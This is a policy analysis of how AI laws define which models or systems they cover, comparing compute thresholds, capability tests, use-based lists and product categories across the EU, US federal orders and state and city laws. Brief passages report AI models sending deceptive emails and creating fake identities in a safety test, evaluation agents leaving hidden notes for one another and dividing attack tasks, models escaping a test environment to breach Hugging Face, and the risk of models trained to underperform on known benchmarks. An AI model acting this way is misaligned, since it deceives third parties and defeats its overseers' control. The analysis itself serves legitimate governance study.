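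The output test excludes some large but narrow models. A chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP is outside because it produces neither language nor pictures. A music generator trained with the same compute meets the test because it can sing lyrics, but the Commission would still exclude it if music were all it could do competently. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if it turns out to have a wide range of abilities. The compute figure and the output test therefore settle only the easy cases, and the rest depend on the functional definition.

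Even the Commission has trouble applying the test consistently. It says that a model for sharpening low-resolution images meets the test because it can generate images. But the written test mentions only models that turn text into images, and this one starts from another image. The mistake doesn't affect the result here, because the Commission then excludes the model as too narrow, but a company with a less obvious case might need to know whether the written test or the Commission's broader reading applies.

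President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, lowered the reporting threshold from 10^26 operations to 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA or protein sequences. Both figures were provisional, and the Secretary of Commerce was to replace them.

A second threshold makes sense when the same amount of compute can produce more danger in one field than in others. Biology was a plausible case. A model that helps design a pathogen does not need to write essays or computer code, so it can be much smaller than a chat assistant. When Epoch AI searched in 2025 for publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP, it found none in biology. A law with only the EU's or California's main threshold would therefore have missed every biological model Epoch AI could find.

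Lowering the general threshold to 10^23 would have been far more burdensome. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted at least 324 models that were probably above that level in May 2025, most of them unrelated to biology. A separate threshold for biology lets the authority examine that field closely without receiving hundreds of reports about small chat models.

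But each new threshold also needs a definition of the field it covers, and companies can dispute that definition. The word "primarily" in the Biden order would presumably have covered a model whose training data was 80% protein sequences. A developer that mixed 45% protein sequences with 55% scientific papers could have argued for the general threshold, which was a thousand times higher, although the papers might make the model more useful to someone planning an attack. Developers at least choose their training data before the run starts, so they know early which threshold applies. They wouldn't know this early if the threshold depended on the model's eventual use.

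Lawmakers can also set several compute thresholds because some duties are more burdensome than others. In the EU, a developer whose model was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations mostly has to document the model, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. Above 10^25, the developer also has to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These two thresholds are easier to defend than a separate one for biological models, because lawmakers don't have to judge how dangerous one field is compared with another.

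### Heim and Koessler's case for compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler argue that compute is the best available first filter, and they give six reasons. They say that compute tracks capability and risk, is easy to calculate, and is known before training. Outsiders such as data centre operators can check it without learning the developer's secrets, and because it rises with cost, a compute threshold spares small firms. Finally, they argue that developers cannot easily evade the threshold, because training the same design with less compute generally produces a less capable model, which also reduces the risk.

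Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use compute to decide whose models to examine, but generally not to decide what the developers must then do. A model above the line would trigger a notification and tests, and the test results would determine which safeguards it needed. A regulator could impose precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, but should lift them if tests showed they were unnecessary. Heim and Koessler found that both the Biden order and the EU AI Act mostly followed this pattern.

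This is a strong argument for using compute in a reporting law in particular, where including a harmless model puts little burden on its developer. A law that banned every model trained with more than 10^26 operations would need a much better proxy, because the developer of a harmless model would lose the product. The filter is worse at handling dangerous models below the line, because they never reach the tests that are supposed to correct for the crude threshold.

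### Hooker's objection and better algorithms

The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued against compute thresholds in 2024. According to *Beyond Training*, she holds that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute does not always mean more risk. She also objects that thresholds ignore how developers can improve a model's answers after training. Heim and Koessler mention her further point that a fixed threshold may soon be obsolete.

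The evidence on algorithms supports her last point. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research finding that every nine months, better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling the compute budget would. At that rate, three years of better algorithms are equivalent to a 16-fold increase in compute. A capability that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023, when the Biden order appeared, would need about 6 × 10^24 by October 2026, which is below both the American and EU thresholds.

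Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper lacks nuance about what thresholds are for. In their view, algorithms improve gradually, which gives regulators time to adjust, and nobody should expect a threshold used as a first filter to measure risk exactly. They add that better algorithms do not determine whether the threshold should go up or down. Regulators might lower it because the same capability needs less compute each year, or raise it because cheaper training brings smaller companies over it and experience may show that models just above it are harmless.

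Their reply rebuts the claim that compute thresholds are useless, but it depends on someone adjusting them, because even gradual change adds up over the life of a statute. The 10^26 threshold has stayed the same through an executive order and three state laws, although California at least requires a yearly review. Some proposals avoid a fixed number by tying the threshold to the largest model in existence.

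The counting rules make this problem worse. AI companies use much of their compute on experiments to find better training methods, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. An Anthropic researcher quoted in the article says these experiments are essential before a company commits to a long and expensive run. The EU's count excludes them because the experiments improve the model only through what people learn from them. A company that uses more compute on experiments and needs a smaller final run as a result will report less compute for an equally capable model.

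Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, illustrates how far compute and capability can diverge. Transformer reports that xAI pre-trained it on more data than any previous model, but that assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that it lacked the other companies' algorithmic improvements. This comparison covers only a few of the most advanced models. It shows that compute is bad at ranking them, but a filter only needs to separate them from ordinary models, and the comparison is much weaker evidence that compute fails at that.

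### Computation at the time of use

Hooker's point about what happens after training has become more important since she made it, because developers now get much of a model's performance from inference compute, as in reasoning models such as o1. A developer can also have a model try the same problem many times and keep the best answer, which works particularly well when a program can check the result, as with code.

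None of this changes the model's training compute. The 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.4 × 10^11 operations to generate one token, so 1,000 attempts at a problem, at 50,000 tokens each, take about 7 × 10^18 operations, roughly a millionth of what its training took. *Beyond Training* suggests that a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers directly might need only 10^24 in one that reasons at length or samples many answers, which is below both the EU and US lines.

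In January 2025, several companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest large training runs, and some researchers expected a shortage of training text. Writing that month in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) concluded that laws based on scale could lose their effect just as new methods were raising the risks. He doubted that the EU's phrase about cumulative compute "used for training" could cover this new source of ability unless it was read quite broadly.

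His forecast about scale was only partly right. According to Epoch AI's figures from mid-2026, the compute used in the largest training runs was still growing about fivefold a year. But he was right that developers would find other ways to improve models, and for a compute threshold, those methods matter more in small models than in large ones. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, because OpenAI seems to have built them on a very large model. It estimates that the small versions, o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini, took less. So the EU presumption would cover o1 and o3 but not the small versions, even though o1-mini is strong in mathematics and coding.

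Total inference compute mostly measures a model's popularity, so adding it to the training total would change what that total measures. Suppose the 70-billion-parameter model gives a billion answers a day, each 500 tokens long. After 90 days it will have used as much compute on answers as on its whole training. The same model on a university's server might never reach that amount, though it would be just as capable. The amount of compute a model can use on a single problem is more relevant to its capability, but users of an open-weight model can set that to whatever they can afford.

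Heim and Koessler propose combining compute with other measures. A capability test would catch a small reasoning model, and a test based on the number of users would catch a model that matters because so many people rely on it. Neither can serve as an early filter, since both need a finished model. Caputo proposes that governments monitor more inputs, including data, inference compute and new algorithms, and require more transparency from developers. Both proposals accept that training compute alone will miss some capable models. A reporting law therefore needs to give the authority a second way to bring in a model below the compute threshold, such as the EU Commission's power to designate one.

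### How many models exceed the lines

Epoch AI's most detailed list, which ends in mid-2025, contains 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Another 22 were probably below that threshold, but Epoch could not rule them out with confidence. Only Grok 3 (4.6 × 10^26) and Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26) had estimates above 10^26. Grok 4 has since joined them with about 5 × 10^26, which is about fifty times the EU threshold and five times the American one. In mid-2026 it was still the largest training run that Epoch knew of. Other models have certainly passed both thresholds since the list ended, but many developers do not publish the figures needed to count them.

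Outsiders' estimates are also rough. When a developer publishes too little about a model's training, Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's test scores. On models whose compute was known, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. In its wider database, Epoch treats its best estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3 and its most speculative ones to within a factor of 30. The entry for Claude Opus 4 is speculative. Epoch thought the true figure was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so it could not be sure the model was above California's line. A regulator relying on public information would have the same problem, which weakens Heim and Koessler's claim that outsiders can check compute. Data centre operators may be able to check it, but no current law requires them to report what they see.

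The best available guide to how many models are now above 10^26 is a May 2025 projection by Epoch AI. It projected about 30 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2027, with lower and upper scenarios of about 10 and 80. For 2030, the lower and upper scenarios were 61 and 528, depending mainly on how much companies invest and how many of them train very large models.

These figures count training runs, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1, a reasoning model built by training V3 further, appear as one model. The EU similarly counts one model when a single provider keeps developing its own model. In California, a developer must publish a new transparency report for each substantially modified version, so there could be many more reports than models in Epoch's projection.

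The EU's lower threshold is under more pressure. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, which dates from 2023, but it had not committed to doing so.

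## Drawing the line by what a system can do or is used for

Lawmakers can name the function that worries them, as either a capability or a use, instead of relying on a proxy such as training compute. A capability is something the model can do. A use is the job people give a system, and the law often relies on the provider to declare it. Suppose a developer licenses the same language model to a bank for scoring loan applicants and to a hospital for scheduling appointments. A rule about the ability to find software flaws would apply equally to both customers' systems, while a rule about credit decisions would cover only the bank's.

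A capability threshold can miss a dangerous model if it is tested too late, or if the testers give it too little time or too few tools. A boundary based on use can miss a system if its provider describes it as something harmless, or if a customer finds a new purpose for it and nobody tells the authority.

### The EU's test for high-impact capabilities

The EU AI Act puts a general-purpose model in its top class if the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51 of the Act does not specify a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) or a pass mark for judging this. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the legislators wanted tools that strongly predict how general, capable and risky a model is.

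Because the test compares a model with its rivals, the bar rises whenever the best models improve. A model that ranked among the leaders in early 2025 might not meet the definition in December 2026, even though its abilities have not changed. A rising bar makes sense if the law is about unknown risks, which are most likely to appear first in the newest models, but less sense for a known danger such as help with making a pathogen. The skill needed to do that harm does not increase when other models get better.

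The presumption above 10^25 FLOP settles most cases without any test. Capability evidence matters when a provider wants its model out of the class. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the provider attach arguments against the classification to its notice. The provider has to show that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception that presents no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model stays in the class.

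Suppose a developer used 1.5 × 10^25 operations to train a model on poorly chosen text, and the model does no better on mathematics, coding and reasoning tests than the leading models of two years earlier. The developer could send the Commission these scores alongside those of today's leading models, and add that the largest known training run used about 33 times as much compute. Showing that its chat assistant refuses dangerous requests would probably help less, because the legal test concerns what the model can do.

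A rebuttal is awkward because the notice is often due before training, whereas the test scores exist only afterwards. A provider can forecast the scores from smaller models, but the Commission can dispute a forecast more easily than actual results. Nothing in Article 52 suspends the provider's duties while the Commission decides, so a cautious company would have to prepare a full risk assessment even for a model it expects to be excluded from the class.

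The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of 60 independent scientists. The criteria, listed in an annex to the Act, include the model's size, training data, test results, level of autonomy, the tools it can use, and its reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, so a designation can rest on popularity as well as capability. DATUREX's *Art. 52 AI Act* states that the Commission can also designate a model that its provider failed to report. A provider must wait at least six months after a designation to ask for a reassessment and must give new and detailed reasons, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*.

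As of early December 2026, there are no reports that the Commission has designated any model this way. In August it designated ChatGPT under a different law, the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The lack of decisions is weak evidence about whether the power works. Enforcement began only in August, and in October the Commission was still reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about their safety measures, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

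### The capability threshold in Executive Order 14409

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 contains no compute presumption. The administration's work on AI safety had sped up after April, when Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software vulnerabilities and strictly limited the model's release, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Trump called off a first signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation.

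The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified set of benchmarks for advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order reserves "such a determination" for the director of the NSA, who must first consult other officials. The phrase may refer only to setting the threshold, which is the subject of the preceding sentence. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* reads it as the power to designate individual models, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as covering both the threshold and the designations.

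The same agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers, and the Federal Register text sets out its three elements. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government can also choose those partners together. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorizes a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

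Cooley points out that the order does not address AI governance outside cybersecurity. A capability threshold covers only the dangers that someone has built a test for, so a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered under the order's benchmarks. According to CBS News, Anthropic reported in September that it had shut down several potential attempts by scientists to use its Claude models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

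### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but would not reveal its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials presented it to leading AI companies the next day. Outsiders' knowledge of the framework comes from people who attended or heard about that meeting.

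Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reports that a covered frontier model is one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". A source told Nolan (2026) the same thing in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) cites sources who described covered models more narrowly, as closed American models with state-of-the-art cybersecurity and hacking skills, as measured by benchmarks. These sources expected companies and the White House to disagree about which models qualify. They thought Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would probably have to work with the administration, while Meta and SpaceX might not.

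If the Journal's version is right, a developer can run its own hacking tests and make an informed guess about whether its system is covered. If the framework also covers other national security risks, the developer might have to consider biology, weapons design or surveillance, without knowing how much ability in any of them is enough for the system to be covered.

The government has since refused to release the text. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October, the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. The accompanying index, described in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), lists a seven-page document dated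 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld that document on grounds that include national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of internal deliberations.

Another 28 of the records are messages to AI companies that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest is from 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials seem to have treated at least one model as covered before they had finished writing the definition of "covered". Also in June, according to Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release*, officials asked OpenAI to offer its next model at first only to users the government had approved.

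### The exclusion of open-weight models

The order does not distinguish between closed and open-weight models. The framework reportedly does, and it states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. This exclusion is not based on capability, since publishing a model's weights does not make it less capable of hacking. It also leaves out the models hardest to control after release, because a company cannot recall downloaded weights.

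One practical reason for excluding open-weight models is that many of the strongest come from Chinese companies, which have little reason to volunteer for an American security review. An industry adviser told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). But this doesn't explain why the framework also exempts open-weight models from American companies such as Nvidia.

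Officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). A week later, a White House official told WIRED that the framework would probably cover open models within months, once they matched the frontier capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. 凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a Chinese account of the WIRED report, adds that some officials feared a double standard: if only closed models could get government approval, business customers might avoid open ones even when they were cheaper. As of early December 2026, there are no reports that the administration has extended the framework.

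The official's remark describes a fixed threshold, the level of Mythos and GPT-5.6, which open models will reach if they keep improving. In August, experts thought open models were only months behind the best closed ones, according to CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026). But a "state of the art" threshold, if it means the best performance at the time, would never cover an open model that always trails by a few months, even after that model could do everything Mythos could do in April. A drafter who wants to cover a known danger should use a fixed level.

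The EU exempts developers who publish a model under an open licence from some documentation duties, but Arab 48 notes that this exemption does not cover systemic-risk models. The EU can take this position more easily because its rules are compulsory and apply to any provider that offers a model on the European market. The companies the EU questioned in August included Chinese ones.

### Predictability and secrecy

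If the threshold is classified, a developer cannot tell before training whether the government will count its model as covered. It can ask, but the testers need something to test, so it gets an answer only after spending most of the money, and that answer applies only to that model. The threshold can also change without notice, because the order requires agencies to maintain the benchmarks as well as develop them. Companies not invited to the August meeting know even less.

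This uncertainty would matter little if companies felt free to skip the voluntary review. Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal that skipping it would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. OpenAI submitted its Astra model, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process productive, according to CBS News. But neither the companies nor the administration has to disclose who took part or what the reviews found.

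The case for secrecy is strongest for the test questions. A developer that knew them could train its model to do badly on them, and a foreign government could learn which hacking techniques worry the United States most. A Semafor columnist adds in *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* that the reviews give the government a head start on new offensive and defensive capabilities, which it would want to keep private. These reasons don't require the administration to hide who decides, what kinds of danger count or how a company can contest a result. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute made the same distinction, telling Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the program works.

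National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has defended the flexible approach by arguing that a formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours of completion. He has a point about statutes that specify a number, as the history of the 10^26 figure shows. But the order already lets an official change the threshold without going back to Congress, and publishing the current version would not slow that official down.

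Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside experts to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as the Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, act as independent assessors. These centres already work for the defence department in secure facilities and do not take money from AI developers. The agencies would still make the final decision. Such a check would not help the public much, but the government could learn from it whether its benchmark measures what it should.

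A small centre in the Commerce Department that assesses AI models was once another source of official test results for outsiders. It has stopped publishing its research, has no permanent leader and receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

### How the time and method of testing change the result

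A capability test measures a particular version of a model under particular conditions. Suppose a model finds a certain flaw in 2% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent of one another. The chance that it finds the flaw at least once in n attempts is:

1 − 0.98^n

The model has a 2% chance of finding the flaw in one attempt, about 51% in 35 attempts, and about 87% in 100. If the law covers any model with at least a 50% chance of finding the flaw, this model is exempt when testers allow 10 attempts and covered when they allow 100. A determined attacker can pay for many attempts, but if the rule doesn't specify how many to allow in testing, whoever designs the test decides whether the model is covered.

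Chance also affects whether a model reaches a threshold. If a model solves 60% of tasks of a certain kind on average, it would reach a 65% threshold on a 50-task benchmark roughly one time in four, because its score would vary by about 7 percentage points (one standard deviation) from one set of tasks to another. A developer whose model scored just above the threshold could reasonably ask for a second test. To avoid such disputes, an authority could use more tasks or treat models that score close to the threshold as covered.

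Testers also choose whether to leave a model's safeguards on. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with important cyber-safety filters switched off. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sent deceptive emails. The Institute traced all 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, so the count is a poor measure of how often such things happen. The test also doesn't show what the models would do with the filters on. For a reporting threshold, testing without filters is the better choice, because someone who steals a model can remove them. A customer deciding whether to buy a chat assistant would want it tested with the filters on.

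In August, officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible. A late version gives the most accurate picture of the product, but it leaves little time to react, and the company may have used the model internally for months. An incident at OpenAI shows this risk. In May, agents evaluating an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, and over time they shared parts of attacks and divided up tasks. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face, which counted 17,600 hacking actions over five days, according to Mitchell. A review 30 days before release would come too late for events of this kind.

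The framework does briefly cover internal use. Axios reports that during the 30-day review the model stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access. But these limits begin when the company hands the model over, on a date the company chooses.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

A definition based on use does not require testing. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to listed uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. The employment uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Providers must register these systems in an EU database and report serious incidents to national authorities.

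These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the amendments adopted this year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems outside regulated products, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

A list of whole fields would cover a great deal of harmless software, so Article 6 of the Act exempts a system that does not pose a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, the system must do at least one of four things:

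- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed, for instance by polishing the language of a letter;
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- do preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating documents.

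A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as a person's performance at work, reliability or behaviour. This rule excludes most of the systems that might otherwise be exempt for doing "preparatory work". A program that ranks applicants before a recruiter reads their files prepares an assessment, but it also profiles them and so remains high-risk.

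The provider decides whether its own system qualifies for the exemption. It must document its reasons before it sells the system and must still register the system in the EU database. The Commission proposed in 2025 to drop the registration requirement, but the European Parliament and member states kept it. Registration is valuable in a reporting law because an authority can review the claimed exemptions and question the doubtful ones. Without it, an exempt system would look the same as one whose provider had never considered the law.

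### Intended purpose

Most of this depends on a system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider knows that purpose before it builds anything, so a company that makes only hiring software can tell at once that the law will cover it. A provider also cannot avoid the law just by excluding hiring in its instructions. If its advertisements promise better recruits, the authority can rely on those.

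The concept works less well for general-purpose tools. A company might sell a chat assistant for drafting and summarising text, and a recruiter might paste in 200 CVs and ask for the best ten. The developer did not intend this use and may never learn of it. Under the Act, whoever changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. That puts responsibility on the party that knows about the use. But a small recruitment firm is unlikely to realise that one request to a chat assistant has made it the provider of a high-risk system, so it will probably not send the authority the report it depends on.

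### Colorado's rewritten law

Colorado has had trouble with a similar boundary. Its 2024 law covered AI systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, consequential decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. A substantial factor was anything generated by AI that assisted in the decision and could alter its outcome. The law required developers and the businesses using their systems to tell the state's attorney general when they discovered that a system had discriminated. Businesses objected to the law's breadth and cost, and legislators postponed its effective date.

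In 2026 they replaced it with a law on automated decision-making technology, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law keeps the idea of consequential decisions but covers technology that materially influences them. It drops much of the earlier law's risk-management requirements and relies mainly on informing the people affected, with explanations and human review after an unfavourable decision. The change reduces what covered businesses must do more than it clarifies which businesses are covered. A business still has to judge how much its software influenced the person who made the final choice.

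Small differences in wording can change the answer, as three versions of a hiring tool show. Each entry gives the most likely reading of the law for an employer there. The New York City column applies Local Law 144, the city's law on hiring tools.

| What the tool does | EU AI Act | Colorado, from 2027 | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converts CVs into a common format | Exempt as a narrow task, but the provider must register it | Outside | Outside, because it gives no score or recommendation |
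| Scores applicants; the recruiter gives the score and the interview equal weight | High-risk | Covered | Outside, because the score does not outweigh the other criterion |
| Rejects the lower-scoring half automatically | High-risk | Covered | Covered |

### What happened under New York City's Local Law 144

Local Law 144, the New York rule that was the source of the term "null compliance", is the best evidence of what companies do when a law's coverage depends on their own description of how they use software. Since July 2023, employers in the city that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion have had to get it independently audited for race and sex bias within the past year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The law applies only if the tool's output substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies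 on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

An outsider cannot observe any of these things. Two employers can buy the same software, and the one that tells its recruiters to give the score the same weight as several other factors has no duties.

To test how much an applicant could find out, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (*Null Compliance*, 2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

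These numbers do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may have used no automated tool, and others may have decided that their tool did not substantially assist anyone. The students may also have missed some posted documents, although an applicant would have had the same difficulty finding them. The study therefore does not estimate the violation rate, which would require knowing how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool.

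The public also cannot tell from the published audits how biased hiring tools in the city are. Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 50% of men and 42% of women, the ratio for women is 0.84. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, and nearly all the ratios in the audits were above that threshold. The tools may really have selected groups at similar rates, but an employer with a bad result had a reason to decide that the law did not apply and to publish nothing.

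The New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of the law's enforcement in December 2025. The city department responsible for the law had received only two complaints about automated hiring tools in about two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors also made test calls about these tools to the city's information line, and three quarters did not reach the right department.

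The two reviews are useful to compare because they covered the same companies. The department found one case and the auditors found 17, which suggests that the department was missing most of the signs of a problem. But the auditors called their cases potential violations because they could not determine from public material how each employer used its software. A group of 32 companies is also too small to give a reliable rate for the whole city.

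The two studies do not isolate the effect of the definition, because Local Law 144 also had small fines, from $500 to $1,500 per violation, and a department that waited for complaints from applicants who often could not know that a tool had scored them. A stricter authority might have received more reports under the same definition, but its inspectors would still have had to ask each employer that had not reported how its recruiters weighed the scores. An EU-style duty to register every claimed exemption would have made that work easier, although an employer willing to break the law could also have failed to register.

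### Closeness to the risk against certainty

Capability and use both track the actual danger more closely than training compute does, but each has a drawback. A developer cannot be sure before training whether its model will cross a capability threshold. It can usually tell in advance whether a use-based boundary will cover it, but the authority then has to trust the provider's description of the use.

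Not knowing before training whether a model will cross the line is a serious problem if crossing it brings expensive duties, because the company has to budget for them and may want to design the model differently. It matters much less if the only duty is to report a test result within a few days, because the developer doesn't need a forecast to do that. The authority still gets the information while there may be time to act. Capability thresholds therefore suit reports about specific dangers, provided the law names the dangers, fixes the level and specifies the test conditions. Executive Order 14409 names one danger but keeps the level and test conditions secret, and the framework reportedly made even the danger less clear.

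A capability threshold also relies on developers' accounts of their own systems. Unless the authority tests every model itself, developers decide when to test, how hard to try and whether to report the result. The problem is more manageable than it is for a rule based on use, because someone else can repeat a capability test on the same model, while nobody can rerun a recruiter's past decision to find out whether the system's score outweighed the interview.

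Rules that protect job applicants or borrowers, however, need to be defined by use, because the same model can draft a bank's newsletter or decide who gets a loan, and testing the model won't show which it does. A drafter can instead make the definition depend less on private judgement. An inspector can check whether software "produces a score for job applicants" by looking at it, whereas whether it "substantially assists discretionary decision making" depends on how much weight the recruiter privately gives the score. The plainer wording would cover some employers whose recruiters ignore the scores. If the rule requires only a short registration, that is a small burden compared with the problems of a law under which 373 of 391 employers can publish no audit and nobody can tell which of them should have.

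## Drawing the line by named products and business lines

Lawmakers can make a boundary even easier to check by naming the products they want to cover. A product-line definition can be a closed list, one that an agency may extend, or a category defined by how companies sell the product.

### How lawmakers write the list

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts duties on very large digital companies, called gatekeepers, but only for services in a closed list of ten categories. The list, set out in the European Commission's *Cases DMA.100013 Apple* (2023), includes search engines, web browsers, operating systems, virtual assistants and cloud computing. The law doesn't cover services outside these categories, however many people use them.

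The EU AI Act has a closed list too, for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products or a safety component of one, and if the product needs an independent safety assessment before sale. A safety component is, roughly, a part that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. Software that stops a lift's doors from closing on a passenger could qualify, but software that picks advertisements for the screen inside would not. A lift manufacturer knows that its product is on the list, but still has to apply a functional test to each piece of software in it.

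The Commission can add to the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as filtering job applications, without new legislation. A new use must fall within one of the eight listed areas and be at least as risky as the uses already there. This lets the list keep up with new products but gives companies less certainty, because a tool that is off the list when development starts may be on it by the time it is sold.

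Marketing can also define the category. New York's 2025 law on AI companions excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. American export rules have used similar wording for chips meant for data centres. Advertisements are public, so it is easy to check how a product is marketed, but sellers write them and can therefore influence whether a rule covers their products.

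### Companion chatbots

California's SB 243, also from 2025, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that talks in natural language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services. The reporting rule therefore covers a product category, with no compute or revenue threshold.

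The law's scope depends mainly on its exclusions. It excludes bots used only for customer service, internal research or technical assistance. It also excludes video game characters that can talk only about the game and can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sexually explicit conduct, and voice-controlled speakers that neither keep up a relationship with the user nor tend to provoke an emotional response.

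Suppose a studio uses a language model to voice an innkeeper in a fantasy game. If the innkeeper discusses only quests and the price of ale, the exclusion applies. If a player says she feels hopeless and the innkeeper responds with sympathy and questions, the studio has probably made a companion chatbot. Language models can talk about almost anything unless a developer restricts them, so coverage depends on how well the studio's filter works, which an inspector can test by playing the game.

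General chat assistants are harder to classify. Many people use them for emotional support, although the developers advertise them for writing and research. California's definition depends on what the system is capable of, so such an assistant could well be covered. In New York, the developer could cite its marketing and the state's narrower definition, which requires a system designed to simulate a sustained relationship. A company could therefore have duties in California and a reasonable argument for exemption in New York, even though both states are concerned about the same conversations.

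### What a list does well and badly

The main advantage of a list is that a company can look itself up. If the list includes browsers, a developer can tell whether its product is one without running a benchmark or estimating training compute, and an inspector can check by downloading the software. The authority also gets a register whose entries it can count. According to the European Commission, the DMA applied to seven companies and 23 of their services at the end of 2025. That year, the Commission removed a service from a company's designation for the first time because the service no longer met the size thresholds.

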